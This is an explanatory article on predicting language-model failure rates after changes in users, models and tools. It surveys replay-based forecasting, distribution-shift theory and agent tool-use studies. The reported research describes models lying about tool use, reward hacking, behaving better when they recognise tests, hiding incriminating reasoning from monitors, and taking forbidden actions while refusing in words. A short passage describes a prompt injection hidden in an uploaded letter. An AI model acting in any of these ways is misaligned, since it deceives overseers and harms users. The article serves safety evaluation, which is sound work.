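*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure the elicitation probability of whole answers with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples that plain repetition needs. The method alters a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, samples from that version, and weights each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. In tests with plain repetition, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer at least once in 10,000 random samples to 74% of 313 harmful requests, compared with 1.6% when it answered each request once with its most likely words.

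Small changes in wording also mattered. Another model, Phi-4, had an estimated five-in-a-trillion chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. With the worst of 25 rewordings, the chance rose to 1.5 in a thousand. Angell and colleagues then accurately predicted the worst case among unseen queries, but they had split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random. Nearly every request must therefore have had rewordings on both sides of the split, which made the task easier than predicting responses to new requests.

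Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) report a less favourable result in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They applied the forecast of Jones and colleagues to real user messages marked as toxic, and measured risk as the chance that the reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they randomly split a set of messages into 250 for testing and 2,050 for deployment, and the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. So the forecast can fail even when both sets come from the same distribution.

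One possible cause is that the highest scores don't follow a straight line. Another is that the test contains no examples of some rare but dangerous type of query, so the line describes only the safer queries. If the dangerous queries make up one in 10,000, a test of 900 has a 9% chance of including any, while a deployment of 90,000 will include about nine. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only the common inputs can predict the scores on the rare ones.

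To fix this, they retrain the model until its riskiest scores follow the line. On the toxic messages, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 while changing the model very little. The training needs scores for many inputs of the kinds that will occur in deployment, so it is of little use for a kind of query that nobody has collected. They also tried it only on models of up to eight billion parameters.

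### New conditions and missing names

All these estimates apply only to further incidents from the same source. If the shop's log predates the refund tool, the 0.3% chance of a new kind of failure applies only to incidents in conversations without that tool.

The estimates also don't identify the unseen failures. The staff may know that at least 45 kinds remain unseen, but not that one of them involves a former husband and an order number, so they can't write a filter for it. They can decide whether to accept the risk or add a protection that works without knowing what the failures are, such as a cap on refunds. To identify the failures, someone has to look for them, for example by letting red teamers explore freely or by replaying real conversations through a new version of the chatbot. The staff can also start a separate log for refund conversations, but it will be empty on the day the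 tool goes live.

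## The ways a failure distribution can change

How useful old test results are after a change depends on what has changed. The shop's old results are nearly useless for refund conversations, but they remain useful in December, when customers ask the same questions as before, with more of them about deliveries.

### Inputs, answers, actions and consequences

Let x be everything the chatbot receives (the message, the conversation so far and any attached files), and let y be the correct reply. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution of x and y, which is how often each pair of input and correct reply occurs. Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the frequency of the inputs, while P(y | x), the probability that y is correct for input x, stays the same. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) credits this notion to Shimodaira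 (2000). In a concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same input can have a new correct reply.

These definitions leave out changes to the system itself and to the effects of its output. The version of the sum that counts harm covers both, with c for the average harm of a failure in each situation:

expected harm = p₁f₁c₁ + p₂f₂c₂ + … + pₙfₙcₙ

| What changes | Example from the shop | Effect on the sum | What the old tests are still good for |
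|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of inputs (covariate shift) | More users in distress | The shares p change | Failure rates within each situation |
| Correct answer (concept shift) | The return period drops from 30 days to 14 | f changes although the replies don't | Staff can mark the old replies again under the new rule |
| Inputs outside the old support | Refund conversations | New terms appear | Analogy only |
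| The model | The supplier replaces the language model | f may change everywhere | Staff can reuse the questions but not the results |
| Possible actions | The chatbot can pay out money | Old situations gain new failures | Failures in what the chatbot writes |
| Consequences | A court makes shops honour their chatbots' promises | c rises | Failure rates, but not harm |

One event often causes several of these changes. The refund tool brings new inputs, a new action and more serious mistakes, and it can produce new failures on old inputs. A customer who asks about her parcel once risked getting a wrong answer, but now the chatbot might also cancel and refund an order she still wants. The chatbot's own behaviour can also cause a change, for example when people hear that it gives refunds easily.

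Concept shift is easy to handle when the shop makes the change, because the staff know the new return period, but nobody announces changes in language. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a word that once expressed a negative feeling and became slang for something positive. A model that learned the old meaning would classify praise as a complaint.

Even with plenty of data, it can be unclear which change has happened. Suppose twice as many customers claim that a parcel never arrived. Perhaps Christmas brought more parcels, and honest and false claims grew at the same rate. Any given claim is then as likely to be honest as before, so this is covariate shift. Or perhaps a fraud forum recommended the shop, and the share of dishonest customers grew while honest and dishonest customers each write as they always did. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms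 with Real-world Data* (2020) calls this prior probability shift, which makes any given claim more likely to be false. Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, the staff can't tell from the data alone which of these two shifts happened, so they would have to investigate some of the claims.

### Reweighting old results

When only the mix has changed, putting the new shares into the sum corrects the old failure rate. Reweighting does the same with individual results. Each result gets a weight, which is the situation's share of use now divided by its share in the test. Suppose the staff tested 10,000 messages at launch. The chatbot failed on ten of the 9,900 ordinary questions and on five of the 100 messages from users in distress. A year later, users in distress write 20% of the messages. Ordinary questions get a weight of 0.80/0.99, or 0.81, and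 messages from users in distress get 0.20/0.01, or 20. The weighted results give the same failure rate as the sum:

(10 × 0.81 + 5 × 20) / 10,000 = 1.08%

The estimate is right on average but imprecise. One failure more or less among users in distress moves it by 0.2 percentage points. With n tests, a situation adds roughly this much to the variance of the estimate:

(new share)² × f / (n × old share)

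The variance therefore grows tenfold each time the old share falls to a tenth of its previous value. In the table, only the share of users in distress in the old mix changes, while the failure rates and the new mix stay fixed. The last column gives the number of fresh tests from the new mix that would be equally precise.

| Old share of users in distress | Expected number in 10,000 tests | Weight | Standard error, in percentage points | Equivalent fresh tests |
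|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1 | 0.10 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 20 | 0.45 | about 530 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 200 | 1.4 | about 53 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 2,000 | 4.5 | about 5 |
| 0% | 0 | undefined | undefined | none |

The staff might not notice the problem. If the old share were 0.01%, about 95% of such tests would contain no failure with a user in distress, and the corrected rate would be about 0.08%, far below the true 1.08%. In most of the other tests, a single such failure would push the corrected rate above 20%.

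When the old share is zero, calculating the weight requires dividing by zero, and there are no old results to multiply by it. Reweighting therefore needs a condition that refund conversations don't meet: anything that can occur in the new setting must have had some chance of occurring in the old one. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) describes this condition as a common addition to covariate shift.

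They also note that in practice the same input is unlikely to appear in both samples. Customers rarely write the same message twice, so the shop can only weight groups of messages, and it has to assume that the failure rate within each group stays the same. Suppose the distressed users were adults in the old sample but are teenagers in the new one, and the chatbot fails 15% of them instead of 5%. The overall failure rate is then 3.08%, but weighting by each group's share would still give an estimate of 1.08%.

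### What theory can guarantee

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked what a test in one setting guarantees about another. Their bound applies to classifiers that give one of two answers, such as the part of the shop's system that decides whether to alert a member of staff. Apart from an allowance for sample size, it is

new error rate ≤ old error rate + ½ × divergence + λ

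The old error rate comes from the original test. The divergence measures how different the new inputs are in ways this type of classifier can detect. Two classifiers that the training method could have produced may disagree with each other at different rates on old and new messages. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two rates for any such pair. Estimating it requires only the messages, not their correct answers.

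The last term, λ (lambda), is the lowest total error that any single classifier of this type can have across both settings. If λ is large, none of them does well in both settings, and training on old messages can't be expected to produce one that does well on new messages.

Whenever the shop's classifier is wrong about a new message, either the best joint classifier is wrong too or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on new messages is at most their rate on old messages plus half the divergence. On old messages, the two classifiers can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. If the old error rate is 2%, half the divergence is 5 percentage points and λ is 1%, the new error rate is at most 8%.

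The shop can measure everything in this calculation except λ. Part of λ is an error rate on new messages, so the shop would need correct answers for new messages to check it. If it had those answers, it could measure its classifier's new error rate directly. In practice, people assume λ is small because one competent classifier could presumably handle both settings.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* gives an example where that assumption fails and nothing in the available data reveals this. In the shop, suppose all old products have odd codes and can't be returned, while all new products have even codes and can. A simple program treats products with codes below a cut-off as returnable and the rest as non-returnable. The old and new codes alternate along the number line, so any cut-off splits the two groups almost identically, and the divergence is tiny. The rule linking codes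 to returns hasn't changed either. Trained only on old products, the program classes everything as non-returnable, which is correct for all the old products but wrong for nearly all the new ones.

Ben-David and colleagues prove that no learning method avoids this problem in general. Without labelled examples from the new setting, neither a small divergence nor a small λ is enough on its own to guarantee success under covariate shift. Even a few checked examples from the new setting are therefore especially valuable. If staff review 300 randomly chosen refund conversations and find no failure, they can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the failure rate is below 1%.

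A bound of this kind also describes the worst case, and for large neural networks it is usually uninformative. When a training method could produce almost any classifier, some pair of those classifiers will agree on the old messages and disagree on the new ones, so the divergence is close to its maximum and the bound allows any error rate.

### Accuracy on the line

Real models often behaved much more regularly than this theory requires. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mainly image classifiers, and tested them both on data like their training data and on data from a different source. They plotted the two accuracies against each other, on a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, and in many cases the models fell almost exactly on a straight line. The line accounted for 98% of the variation between models for satellite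 images taken several years later, and over 99% for newly collected versions of a standard photo test.

Accuracy usually dropped in the new setting, but by a predictable amount, and the models that did best on the old data also did best on the new. If a shop could count on this pattern, it would pick the chatbot that scored best on the old test. To predict the new failure rate, it would first have to test several models on new data to find the line relating old scores to new ones.

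Miller and colleagues found exceptions themselves, including one in detecting tumours in tissue images. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from the hospitals in their training data, accuracy on images from another hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) re-examined the hospital data in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* and found that better accuracy on the old data could even go with worse accuracy on the new. They saw the same pattern to varying degrees in four of five other datasets. Some earlier work missed it because it pooled models with different starting points and compared them only after the same amount of training. One cause is a shortcut that works only in the old setting, like the colour rule that separated black dogs from white cats. A classifier that relies more on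 colour does better on the old pictures but worse on white dogs.

Errors in the training data can make this worse. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained over 400 classifiers on satellite images in which the region gave a misleading clue to the answer. With correct labels, models that were more accurate on the old data were also more accurate on the new data. When they corrupted labels with a probability of 50% and let the models memorise them all, the models that did better on the old data did worse on the new. In a simpler experiment with noisy labels, more training data raised accuracy on the old data but lowered it on the new.

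A good overall line can also hide groups for which it fails. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for such groups in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. According to MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, Salaudeen trained thousands of models and picked out the examples in the new data that the models most accurate on the old data got wrong. Such a search will always find some examples, so the important result is that they formed coherent groups rather than a random scatter. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes the line to test sets that leave out the shifts in which shortcuts do harm.

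The evidence on language models is mixed too. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that accuracy followed a line in question answering and text classification, even across models whose original training texts differed. It also gives a way to find the line without knowing the correct answers. Researchers fine-tune several versions of a model (train it further for a particular task) and count how often the versions agree on the new inputs. Where accuracy follows a line, agreement tends to follow the same one. On three shifts in text data, the best variant of this method predicted accuracy with an average error of 3% to 12%. But if every version of the shop's chatbot misreads the refund rules in the same way, the versions will agree on wrong answers.

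In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared loss across more than 6,000 saved training stages of language models. Loss is high when a model gives the correct text a low probability. Loss on one dataset predicted loss on another along a smooth curve. The training text largely determined the curve, and the model's size and design hardly affected it. A model with low loss can still fail often. One model followed its curve closely on a set of science questions but never did better than guessing.

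In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) divided English prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million real queries to OpenAI models, by date, type of user and place. They then tested models on one group's prompts, comparing models fine-tuned on that group with models fine-tuned on another. Across 192 such comparisons, a language model acting as judge preferred the better-matched model 73% of the time on average, and 88% of the time when the groups were different types of user. So a shop's chatbot trained on last year's customers will probably give worse answers to new ones. However, the models tested were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and a model can lose a comparison without giving a wrong answer.

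In all these experiments, the models did the same kind of task before and after the shift. None of them gained a refund tool.

### How finely to class failures

A sceptic might object that none of these failures is new. Suppose a customer uploads a letter from a courier containing a hidden instruction, and the chatbot obeys it and pays a refund into a stranger's account. The sceptic would say that the chatbot followed a bad instruction, just as it did when it gave a discount to a customer who told it to ignore its rules. On this view, there are perhaps a dozen kinds of failure, such as following a bad instruction, stating a falsehood or missing a warning sign. New tools and users only create new occasions for them, and the shop can test for every kind before launch.

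Wide classes are legitimate, and they collect evidence faster. But the failure distribution can change even when the list of classes stays the same, because it also includes how often each kind of failure occurs. The class "the chatbot failed" contains every failure before and after any change, so it is useless for planning. At the other extreme, if every incident is its own class, every failure is new and a log of old ones is useless.

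How wide a class of failures should be depends on its use. A class is useful for forecasting if the failure rate measured in old conditions holds in new ones. It is useful for repair if a fix that works on some of its failures also works on the rest. A class can be useful for one purpose but not the other. The hidden groups that Salaudeen and colleagues found are a reason for caution in forecasting, because the failure rate for a wide class can look stable while part of the class gets worse.

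The class "invents a company policy" covers both the Air Canada and the Cursor chatbot failures. It is a poor class for forecasting, because the rate at which an airline's chatbot misstates its bereavement fares can't be used to estimate how often a software company's chatbot will make up a device limit. It may be a good class for repair, because a filter that blocks any rule it can't find in the company's written policies would probably have stopped both failures. Adding the correct bereavement rule to Air Canada's instructions would have helped only Air Canada, so the narrow class is the right one for that fix.

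It is harder to predict how often the chatbot will obey a hidden instruction. Suppose that in the old tests it obeyed 2% of the customers who told it to ignore its rules. We have little reason to expect the same rate for instructions hidden in letters. The chatbot can treat a demand for an undeserved discount as suspicious in itself, but it has to read the courier's letter and use some of its contents, such as the tracking number. Only tests with such letters can establish the rate.

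The fixes also differ. Training the chatbot to refuse customers' improper demands may not stop it from following instructions hidden in letters. A rule that text in a letter can never trigger a payment would block payments prompted by those instructions, but not payments prompted by a pushy customer. A cap on refunds limits the damage from both failures and from arithmetic errors, which don't involve following a bad instruction, so for this fix it is useful to group all three as overpayments.

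The sceptic could still be right about a particular class. To show this, the sceptic would have to define the class and predict its failure rate before the chatbot starts reading letters. If the chatbot then obeys about 2% of the hidden instructions, "followed a bad instruction" is a good class for forecasting.

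## How well old conversations predict a new chatbot's failures

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI have already made the kind of advance prediction that the sceptic would need for changes of model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they replayed old ChatGPT conversations through newer models and used the replies to forecast how often each model would misbehave after release. Their study is the strongest evidence that past use can predict future failure rates. It also measures how much of the forecasting error comes from changes in what people write.

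### Replaying conversations

Suppose the shop's supplier offers a new language model. The staff draw old conversations at random, cut each one off after a customer's message, and let the new model write the next reply, which no customer sees. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the staff's list. The staff add any new kinds and settle the grading instructions. A grading model then measures how often each kind occurs, and these rates are the forecast. After launch, the same grading model applies the same instructions to real conversations with the new model.

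OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. In the sum, the shares p come from the old conversations and the failure rates f come from the new model. A random sample of the old conversations contains each situation in roughly the right proportion, so it doesn't need reweighting.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4 they forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished work. They publicly registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release. After the release they improved the simulation and revised the forecasts, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2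 were retrospective.

The sample left out conversations with attached files, conversations from business accounts and all API traffic. Other companies use the API to build products on OpenAI's models, and a chatbot like the shop's would normally use it too, so the results are only indirect evidence about the shop's customers.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's older test consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. It covers nine categories of harmful content, which gives 27 comparisons across three model changes. In 13 of them, the rate of harmful content in real use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of those 13, and the older test did so in seven.

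Extremist content accounts for part of that gap. The older test found none in any of the four models, so it predicted no change three times, and Williams and colleagues counted each of those predictions as a miss. Without extremism, the simulation was right nine times out of ten and the older test seven. In the 14 comparisons with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the older test nine times, so neither did much better than chance.

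The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecast for lying about tools is impressive because the rate had tripled, and nothing in GPT-5.2's own record suggested that it would. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall steeply, but it rose to 21 times the forecast.

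OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across all three releases was off by a factor of 1.5. Failure rates span several orders of magnitude, so this is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones. But the median change in harmful content from one model to the next was also about 1.5-fold, so predicting no change would have been about as accurate.

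Williams and colleagues tested that assumption. Their first registered hypothesis was that the simulation would beat a forecast that rates would stay the same as last time, and the GPT-5.4 results did not support it. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average. The scoring rule gives frequent misbehaviour more weight, so three categories largely decided the average. The simulation did better on lying about tools and worse on fabricated facts and calculator hacking. It scored better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the nine steadier ones. A developer doesn't know in advance which categories will be steady, so a method that does well on large changes is still useful, even if it adds noise elsewhere.

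The second hypothesis was that the simulation would forecast rates better than the older test. It did in six of nine categories, but the researchers corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat this result as confirmation.

The researchers all worked for the company whose products they studied, and outsiders can't repeat the main analysis because the conversations are private. In their favour, they published results that went against their method and corrected a copying error in the registered data that had made the naive forecast look worse than it was.

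The grading is harder to check because a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, labelled both the simulated replies and the real ones. If it missed half of all lies, the forecast and the measured outcome would both be halved and would still agree. The study therefore shows that replay can predict how many failures the grader will count. Judging how close that count is to the true number requires separate checks of the grader, which OpenAI had carried out for earlier safety reports.

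### Changed conversations or a faulty simulation

A forecast can fail because people write different things to the new model, or because the simulation runs the model under conditions that differ from real use. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. If those replies misbehave at a different rate from the real ones, the difference comes from the simulation, because the conversations are the same. The rest of the forecast error comes from changes in what people write. It is the difference in misbehavior rates between replaying GPT-5.2's conversations and GPT-5.4's, with the model and simulation held fixed.

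Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from what real users get, and they have since changed that setup. Web searches are a lasting problem because the same search returns different pages months later.

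A change of model barely affected the shares p, at least over a short period. The GPT-5.2 conversations date from December and January, and the GPT-5.4 ones from March. A category's rate often varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions during that time. The researchers concluded that they should probably have used only the most recent conversations.

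The method regenerates only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how a user would respond to the new model or where the conversation would go next. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, which is reassuring for failures that occur within a single reply. A teenager's late-night conversation is a harder case, because the old model wrote all the earlier replies and the new one might have led her to a different topic an hour earlier.

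### New and rare failures

Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour the researchers knew of in ChatGPT over the whole period. No new tool or group of users caused it. OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, meaning that training had rewarded the model for something its developers didn't want. The old conversations contained no examples of it, but some of their questions led GPT-5.1 to do it, and the automated audit would have found it before release. Old inputs can therefore be enough to reveal a new failure that comes from the model alone.

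The third registered hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in more than about 0.003% of replies. The audit of some 700,000 real conversations found no new kind, which is consistent with the hypothesis. Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit catches every new kind that appears at least ten times, and they tested this assumption on chat only with calculator hacking. The threshold follows from the assumption and the sample size, because a failure at that rate would appear about 20 times on average and would have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times.

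OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes a related check on coding work. The researchers used a model to monitor transcripts and rate the severity of misbehaviour from 0 to 4. They deleted one known category of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions to see whether it would still detect such cases. The monitor rated 95% of the severity 3 cases at 2 or higher, but fewer than half at 3. Staff mainly reviewed transcripts rated 3 or 4, so they could easily have missed a new kind of failure that the monitor had flagged with a lower rating.

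Some failures are too rare for replay to measure. OpenAI says the lowest rate it could measure in its experiments was about one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Extreme-value forecasts might estimate the rates of rarer failures, but only for failures that someone has already identified.

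### Replaying the work of an agent

Old conversations are harder to replay when the model uses tools. If the new model opens a file that the old one never opened, the log doesn't contain the result. Connecting the new model to live systems would supply it, but an untested model could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues tested whether a language model could simulate a coding agent's tools, using about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to the company's agent, Codex. The simulator had the record of the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a collection of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. A judge built on GPT-5.4 then compared the real ending of a task with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. When the simulator lacked the extra material, the judge picked the simulated ending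 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Simulated endings can look real and still contain too few failures, so failure rates matter more than realism. When GPT-5.4 redid its own tasks in the simulation, it misbehaved about as often as it had in reality, with the difference just about within the margin of error. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

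Later releases have provided few checks on the method. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that the company could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts for ChatGPT with the outcomes, because it had since changed the simulation. For coding work, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, would more often take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring inside OpenAI then found an increase of similar size. The method succeeded in this case, but the check covered only one company's own staff, doing the kind of work that filled the earlier logs.

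Nothing in these experiments resembles the shop's refund tool. All the ChatGPT forecasts concern successive models of one family, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. The shop could still learn something by giving the chatbot a simulated refund tool, replaying last year's conversations, and checking whether it refunds people who only asked where their parcel was. But the shop would have no past responses from the payment system to make the simulation realistic, and last year's conversations include nobody who wrote in because they had heard that the chatbot gives refunds easily.

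### Conversations from two or three years earlier

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the method with much older conversations. They took about 100,000 from WildChat, whose users had agreed to let their conversations be published in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Five newer OpenAI models wrote the final replies, and the researchers compared how often 19 kinds of misbehaviour occurred in those replies and in recent ChatGPT use.

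For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecasts were within a factor of about three on average. In their own version of the comparison, Williams and colleagues report average errors of 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent conversations. GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking about as often on the old questions as in real use, although neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 was known for it. The forecasts were still useful, though two or three years of change in what people ask chatbots had made them less accurate.

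A factor of three is still a wide margin, because in 23 of the 27 comparisons of harmful content, the rate changed by less than that from one model to the next. WildChat can indicate which failures are common, but it only weakly predicts whether a new model is safer than the last. When Williams and colleagues used it to predict which of two models would do better, they were right 64% of the time.

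The forecasts were worst for the six categories closest to the work of agents, which include lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report that raw errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold across all eight misalignment categories, since six of the eight are the agent-like ones. A few extreme ratios may explain the discrepancy. Errors were also significantly larger on a second measure, which allows for chance in rare events, so the evidence that they were larger is stronger than the evidence for the 37-fold figure.

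This is probably because WildChat contains little such work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. The comparison probably understates the problem, because the real rates came from ChatGPT, where people delegate far less than they do in Codex.

### When a model recognises a test

Replaying old conversations also helps with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its test results will understate how often it fails in use, and running more of the same tests doesn't correct this.

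A model's ability to recognise tests can also make a fix look better than it is. When OpenAI trained its o3 model not to act covertly, the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The company cautioned that models' growing ability to recognise tests might have distorted the result. A model that has learned to behave well only when it seems to be being checked may get the same test score as one that has learned to behave well all the time.

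Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation was a test. They searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for remarks about being tested for good behaviour. They also searched it for metagaming, meaning any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model.

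| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Purpose-built tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Remarks about being tested for good behaviour | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% in tests of behaviour, none in tests of ability |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

Models can recognize purpose-built tests by features such as exam-style questions. Replayed conversations have few such features because real people wrote the messages for their own reasons. The match in the table is good evidence for GPT-5.2, but a more capable model might recognize a replay, for instance by noticing that it did not write the earlier replies.

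Developers still need purpose-built tests because dangerous situations are too rare in ordinary conversations, but models' awareness of being tested is now a serious problem. One example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The news site Transformer quoted Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, as saying that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment, because it recognised tests more often.

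Replay may avoid this problem, but it could undercount misbehaviour if a new model reveals less in its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to write incriminating things in its chain of thought, which OpenAI's earlier graders relied on to detect deception. If the Astra monitor relies on it too, some of the drop in flags may be due to misbehaviour going undetected.

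## Failures that came with tools, retrieval and actions

Last year's conversations can't show how the shop's chatbot will handle refunds, because none of them ended in a payment. Even if the chatbot reliably tells people when they aren't owed a refund, it might still pay them once it can. Three studies from 2026 tested whether models' words predict their actions, and in all three, models that used the right words also took forbidden actions.

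Tools can make an existing failure more harmful. For example, a model that would have wrongly advised a user to delete a file can now delete it itself. Tools can also introduce failures that a model could not produce by only writing replies, such as those that require lasting memory or a second agent. Tests of written replies can reveal a tendency to give bad advice, but they can't reveal these new failures.

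### The same request with and without tools

The simplest comparison is in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026), which tested two models that anyone can download and run, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B. The models were asked to transfer money in a simulated bank, where the rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum into several transfers. Each model received the same 250 requests without tools, with a transfer tool that let violations through, and with one that blocked them. None of the requests was an attack. Some were plain, while others called the transfer an internal adjustment, required arithmetic, claimed authority or described an emergency.

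With a tool, Llama broke or tried to break the rules on 63% of the plain requests and 85% of the supposed internal adjustments. Mistral did so on none of the plain requests but on 76% of the adjustments. Without tools, Llama never gave advice that broke the rules, but Mistral gave such advice on up to 18% of requests, depending on their type. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that both models complied perfectly without tools.

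In one example, the model refused in chat to move $2,000 as an internal correction, citing the limit. With the tool, it made two transfers of $1,000. Similarly, a cap on each refund would not stop the shop's chatbot from paying the same customer twice, so the cap has to apply to the total.

A model without a transfer tool can't make a transfer, whatever the rules say, so its refusal in chat is weak evidence that it would respect a limit on transfers if it had the tool.

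*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) was broader, with 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. Each request had a chat version, a version with tools, and a version with tools and added pressure to comply. This gave 384 matched sets of harmful requests for each of five open models. A program checked every tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health data or placing an order without approval.

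The main measure is how often a harmful request that a model refused in chat led to an unsafe call in the ordinary tool version. The last column below is derived from the overall rates of unsafe calls in the same study.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls on requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls on the other harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
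| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Chat refusals did give some indication of which requests would lead to unsafe calls. Llama was about half as likely to make an unsafe call on a request it had refused in chat as on one it hadn't. For Qwen, the difference was small, and the published figures are uncertain by up to nine percentage points. Refusal rates were a poor guide for choosing between models. Qwen and Llama refused equally often in chat, but Qwen made unsafe calls more than twice as often.

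A model can have a low rate of unsafe calls because it seldom uses its tools. Command R called a tool on 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It used tools on 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

Under added pressure, the share of refused requests that still led to unsafe calls rose to 66% for Qwen and 35% for Mistral, but did not rise for the other three models. Safety reminders in the standing instructions lowered the share for all five. Gemma's fell from 25% with neutral instructions to 3% with reminders, and Qwen's fell from 63% to 39%.

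Some of the gap may come from the wording rather than the tools, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, because the study's tool versions named specific tools and its chat versions didn't mention any. Sending the tool wording to a model without tools would help separate the two effects.

### Refusing in words while making the call

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) compared what a model said with what it did in the same run. It measured how far someone who read only the final reply would be misled about the model's actions. Every run had tools, so the study can't show what adding tools changed.

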